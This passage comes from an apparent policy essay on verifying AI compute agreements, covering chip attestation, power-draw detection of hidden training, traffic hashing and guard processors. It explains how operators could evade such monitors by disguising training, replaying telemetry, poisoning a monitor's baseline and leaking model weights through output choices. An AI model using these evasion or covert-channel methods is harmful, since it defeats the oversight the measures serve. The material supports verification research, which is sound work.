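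Commercial pressure is part of the reason, as Aarne and Petrie explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Chipmakers hurry to release products, and most buyers cannot judge how secure a chip is. Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design, with experts from rival countries able to demand a justification for every choice. They mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, which shows how hard it is to settle such suspicions after a design is finished.

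Even if the design is sound, the 10,000 chips at the site may not match it. If someone had altered 100 of them, the regulator would have to examine 295 chips, by the IAEA's sampling formula, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the examination destroyed the chips, it would cost about $9 million, based on the $30,000 price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

Taking a chip apart might also miss a flaw or alteration. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which a laboratory removes and scans one at a time. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. This would work for a flaw that all the copies share, but if someone had altered only one copy, the laboratory would see the change only if it happened to scan the altered layer of that copy.

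Joint-use rules would also give the regulator control of updates. The chipmaker normally signs firmware for its own chips, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to the regulator. The regulator would then have to review every release. Data centres update their chips far more often than the IAEA changes its equipment, so slow reviews could leave many known flaws unpatched. As a compromise, the regulator could allow urgent patches immediately but treat reports from the patched chips as unauthenticated until it had reviewed the patch.

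Each report also covers only the moment of the challenge. If a chip runs unapproved firmware for six hours a day, one challenge at a random time has a 25 per cent chance of catching it, and ten such challenges have a 94 per cent chance. The regulator would have to require a reply within seconds, before the operator could restart the chip with approved firmware.

Under Tolk and Zendel's three grades of reliance, the reports would support some conclusions better than others.

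| What the regulator wants to know | How far it could rely on the signed reports |
|---|---|
| Are these 10,000 genuine chips with approved firmware? | With extra measures, such as sealed servers and random inspections, if it trusts the chipmaker. Otherwise only as a consistency check |
| Are they at the declared site? | As a consistency check, if it also times the replies |
| Are there other chips at the site? | Not at all |
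| What are the chips computing? | Not at all |

The last answer could change if chips gained a trustworthy way to report their workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such attestation as still needing research and development before governments could use it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that some of the necessary monitoring firmware does not yet exist.

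### Three ways to get a second reading

The regulator could ask for a second copy of each report, taken from the data centre's network before the operator's software handles it. This resembles the shared scale whose signal splits after the electronics. The regulator can already detect any change made after the split by checking the chip's signature, so the second copy mainly helps it detect missing reports. If the operator's software discarded reports from 50 chips with unapproved firmware, the regulator's copy would still include them. But if a chip produced a false measurement of its own firmware, both copies would contain the same error.

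Separate verification software lets a regulator do its own calculation, just as a separate weight indicator does for inspectors. But the inspectors' indicator calculates the weight from a raw voltage, while the regulator's software receives a hash that the chip has already computed. Damico's warning that separate electronics can give false confidence therefore applies even more strongly to chips.

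A power meter or network tap is the closest equivalent to a separate transducer, because the chip's firmware is not involved in producing the reading. But two load cells under one cylinder should agree because they measure the same weight. A power meter measures electricity and the chip's report lists firmware, so the regulator cannot compare the reading with the report directly. It first has to know what work the operator claims the chips did and how much power that work should draw.

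A power meter cannot confirm that firmware is approved, but it may reveal forbidden training, which is the regulator's main concern. It also has a weakness similar to that of the scale's shared platform, because an operator can change how much power a chip draws by choosing which programs it runs.

### Recognizing work from its power draw

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even when the models were new to it. At that accuracy, measuring each of the 10,000 chips once would produce about 300 wrong answers.

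Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the remaining one. An extra check for a brief dip in power when training updates the model raised the lowest results to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

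Chips can also report their own power draw and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method's average accuracy was 98 per cent, but that it detected only 43 per cent of the hardest disguised cases. The readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could replay old readings from permitted work. An outside probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

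Another approach is to build a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. Although the monitor had been given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

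The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 monitors would send the regulator about 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the regulator would clearly need a way to combine results from different monitors. It could, for example, investigate only when hundreds of chips raised alarms together, since a large training run uses many chips at once.

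The monitor also depends on a recording of only the declared work, which the regulator has to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that about 90 seconds of training, mixed into 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, could stop the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training. The problem did not show up as false alarms, and a test with openly run training would not have exposed it, because the monitor still detected open training. Kimpson compares this to warhead verification, where inspectors have to establish that their reference item is genuine. The regulator's staff would therefore have to be sure that nothing else was running while they made the recording.

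A meter on the whole site's supply would be simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that did no training. Over a full day, it caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale tests, that disguise also made training need roughly two to four times as much computing. The results are promising, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real data centre's power supply, where other equipment may have a similar rhythm.

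### Computing has no material balance

The regulator can count chips much as inspectors count fuel assemblies. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the building. These measures would answer two of the regulator's questions better than any signature could: where the chips are and whether there are others.

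No similar count exists for the work the chips do, because a completed calculation leaves nothing an inspector can weigh, whereas plutonium that enters a plant has to be somewhere. The nearest substitute is energy, since every operation uses some, but the amount varies widely. On one NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mostly on the number format.

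This variation gives an operator a way to hide work. If the chip does its declared work in a 16-bit format, each operation might use from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, and the regulator has to allow for the higher figure. An operator who does the work at the lower figure saves 1.09 trillionths of a joule per operation. A hidden operation in an 8-bit format can use as little as 0.51 trillionths of a joule, so the energy saved on one declared operation is enough for about two hidden ones.

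The hidden work also needs time on the chip. In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, declared work fills 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The 8-bit format runs twice as fast, so the hidden work could amount to

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

or 116 per cent of everything the chip could have done in the declared format. This is an upper limit, since an operator may be unable to achieve all the favourable conditions together. But a schedule that they constructed, which used the same energy as honest work, hid at least 41 per cent.

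The table shows how long hidden work at the 10,000-chip site would take to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. The times are calculated as if the same percentages applied to H100s and the hidden work ran at each chip's full rated speed, about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| What limits the hidden work | Hidden share of capacity | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
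| Power meter alone, worst case | 116% | 100 days |
| Power meter alone, constructed schedule | At least 41% | 280 days or less |
| Power meter, repeated work and the tightest restrictions | 5.9% | 5.4 years |

The last row applies only if the regulator repeats the declared work under known operating conditions. Even 5.9 per cent is well above the uncertainty of about 1 per cent that inspectors expect at a reprocessing plant.

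### Checking traffic and repeating work

A regulator could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would hash all of this data. The operator would keep the originals. The regulator would later choose hashes at random and require the matching data, which a secure facility would check against the declared work. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records would give the regulator a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

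Optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals that matter to it, so neither would have to trust the other's processor. The device also needs random numbers, which one side could use to send hidden messages, as Simmons showed with digital signatures. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have each side commit to a number before revealing it, then combine the two numbers.

Unlike EDAS, which did not alter the operator's signal, the proposed device would rewrite parts of the traffic and delay it to remove hidden messages. An operator could reasonably ask how a device failure would affect its customers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. They say the design still needs testing.

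The device would also leave a large gap, because an AI model can often give several acceptable answers and an operator could choose among them to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could escape even if the regulator repeated the work. At their assumed output of 2,000 tokens a second per chip, 10,000 chips could leak 2 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in 46 days. Several groups are working on making the models' calculations exactly repeatable, which would narrow the gap.

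Taps between individual chips would reveal more about the chips' work, but Baker and colleagues warn that the fastest connections are proprietary and would need new hardware. A single tap could also fill a one-terabyte disk within ten seconds, so the regulator would have to keep only samples.

The regulator could also repeat randomly chosen pieces of the operator's work, much as Hatcher and colleagues wanted inspectors to remeasure samples. If 1 per cent of the declared pieces were false, repeating 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false piece. The regulator would still have to recognize it, and Baker and colleagues note that operators might be able to construct records of training that never happened. Undeclared work would not be in the sample, so the regulator would have to combine this method with a limit on total computing.

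Repeating the work on the same model of chip might miss a flaw or hidden function that both chips share. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its programs to run on different hardware. The chip could also be imitated in software, but one of their interviewees put the overhead at around 10,000 times. Whatever hardware they use, both sides need a computing centre that neither fears will leak secrets or falsify results, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

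### A guard processor beside each chip

A regulator that cannot trust a complicated AI chip could put a simpler processor beside it. Aarne and Petrie describe a "guarantee processor" that would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and produce verifiable statements about what the chip did. Sandia's controllers at the Fast Critical Assembly followed the same principle. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

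Rival countries that could not agree on one processor could each supply their own. All data would pass through both, and the equipment would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie give 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost as an example of the added expense, which would be $15 million to $30 million for the site's 10,000 chips. An accidental fault in either processor would also stop the chip, so operators would have the same complaint as the owner of a crane with a sealed sensor.

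To check that factories were making the processors correctly, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 and imaging at least some of those in detail. If a supplier had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. If it had altered ten, the chance would be only 1 per cent. Ten altered devices would be of little use for secretly training a large model, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one might be enough to steal a finished model. The same sampling plan may therefore suit a rule against secret training but be nearly useless for a rule against stealing models.

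### The case for relying on the chipmaker

The best argument for using the chipmaker's evidence is that it could cover so many chips. As O'Gara and colleagues emphasize, a few companies design and make most advanced AI chips. An agreement with one of them could therefore cover a large share of the world's AI computing. NVIDIA was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Those chips already had keys when they left the factory, while fitting a probe to every one would have been an enormous job.

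Signed reports also cost very little and arrive within seconds, so a regulator can request them every hour. They may also protect secrets better than outside sensors do. A list of chip identities and firmware versions reveals little about an operator's models. Magnetic signals from chips can reveal more, and researchers have used them to work out the structure of the AI models running on those chips. A regulator with a sensitive probe on each chip might therefore learn more than the operator agreed to share, which is what operators of enrichment plants feared about their load cells.

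Baker and colleagues also argue that trustworthy functions inside future chips would have direct access to the chips' code and data, whereas outside sensors can only infer what a chip is doing.

This is a good case for collecting the reports, and for many purposes it is enough. A domestic regulator looking for careless companies or ordinary smugglers does not need protection against a national intelligence agency. Even an inspectorate that distrusts the chipmaker can treat a mismatch as a reason to visit, for example if 60 of the 10,000 chips report the wrong firmware.

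The case is weaker when all the reports match, because the 10,000 reports depend on one company's keys and firmware and so are not separate pieces of evidence. If that company made a mistake or obeyed a secret order, all of them could be wrong, just as one program in a plant's central computer could falsify every tank reading. A few hundred physical inspections would add more independent evidence than another 10,000 signed reports.

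### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some of the strongest objections to the nuclear comparison come from people who want AI agreements to be verifiable. Cankaya and colleagues write that computing power has "a much more dual-use nature than fissile materials". A nuclear inspector mainly has to notice that material has gone missing, while an AI regulator may have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on chips that never move. This makes the rules harder to write and the readings harder to interpret. The difference matters less for authentication, because a regulator has to know whether a reading is true before deciding what it means.

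The amount of computing that matters also changes, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, by contrast, has a physical basis. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that rules based on any fixed amount of computing could prevent violations indefinitely. Hidden capacity of 5.9 per cent might be tolerable today but too much in a few years, so a regulator would have to review its margins regularly.

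Governments may be unwilling to pay as much for AI chip inspections as they do for nuclear inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, accepts that AI security has tended to be a lower priority, but expects this to change if the risks become more pressing. Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear safeguards, provided researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to verify the chips.

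Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand later. Governments can expand inspection rights and staff this way, but hardware is harder to change later, as the costly retrofits at Rokkasho showed. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion if today's chips proved too insecure for a later agreement.
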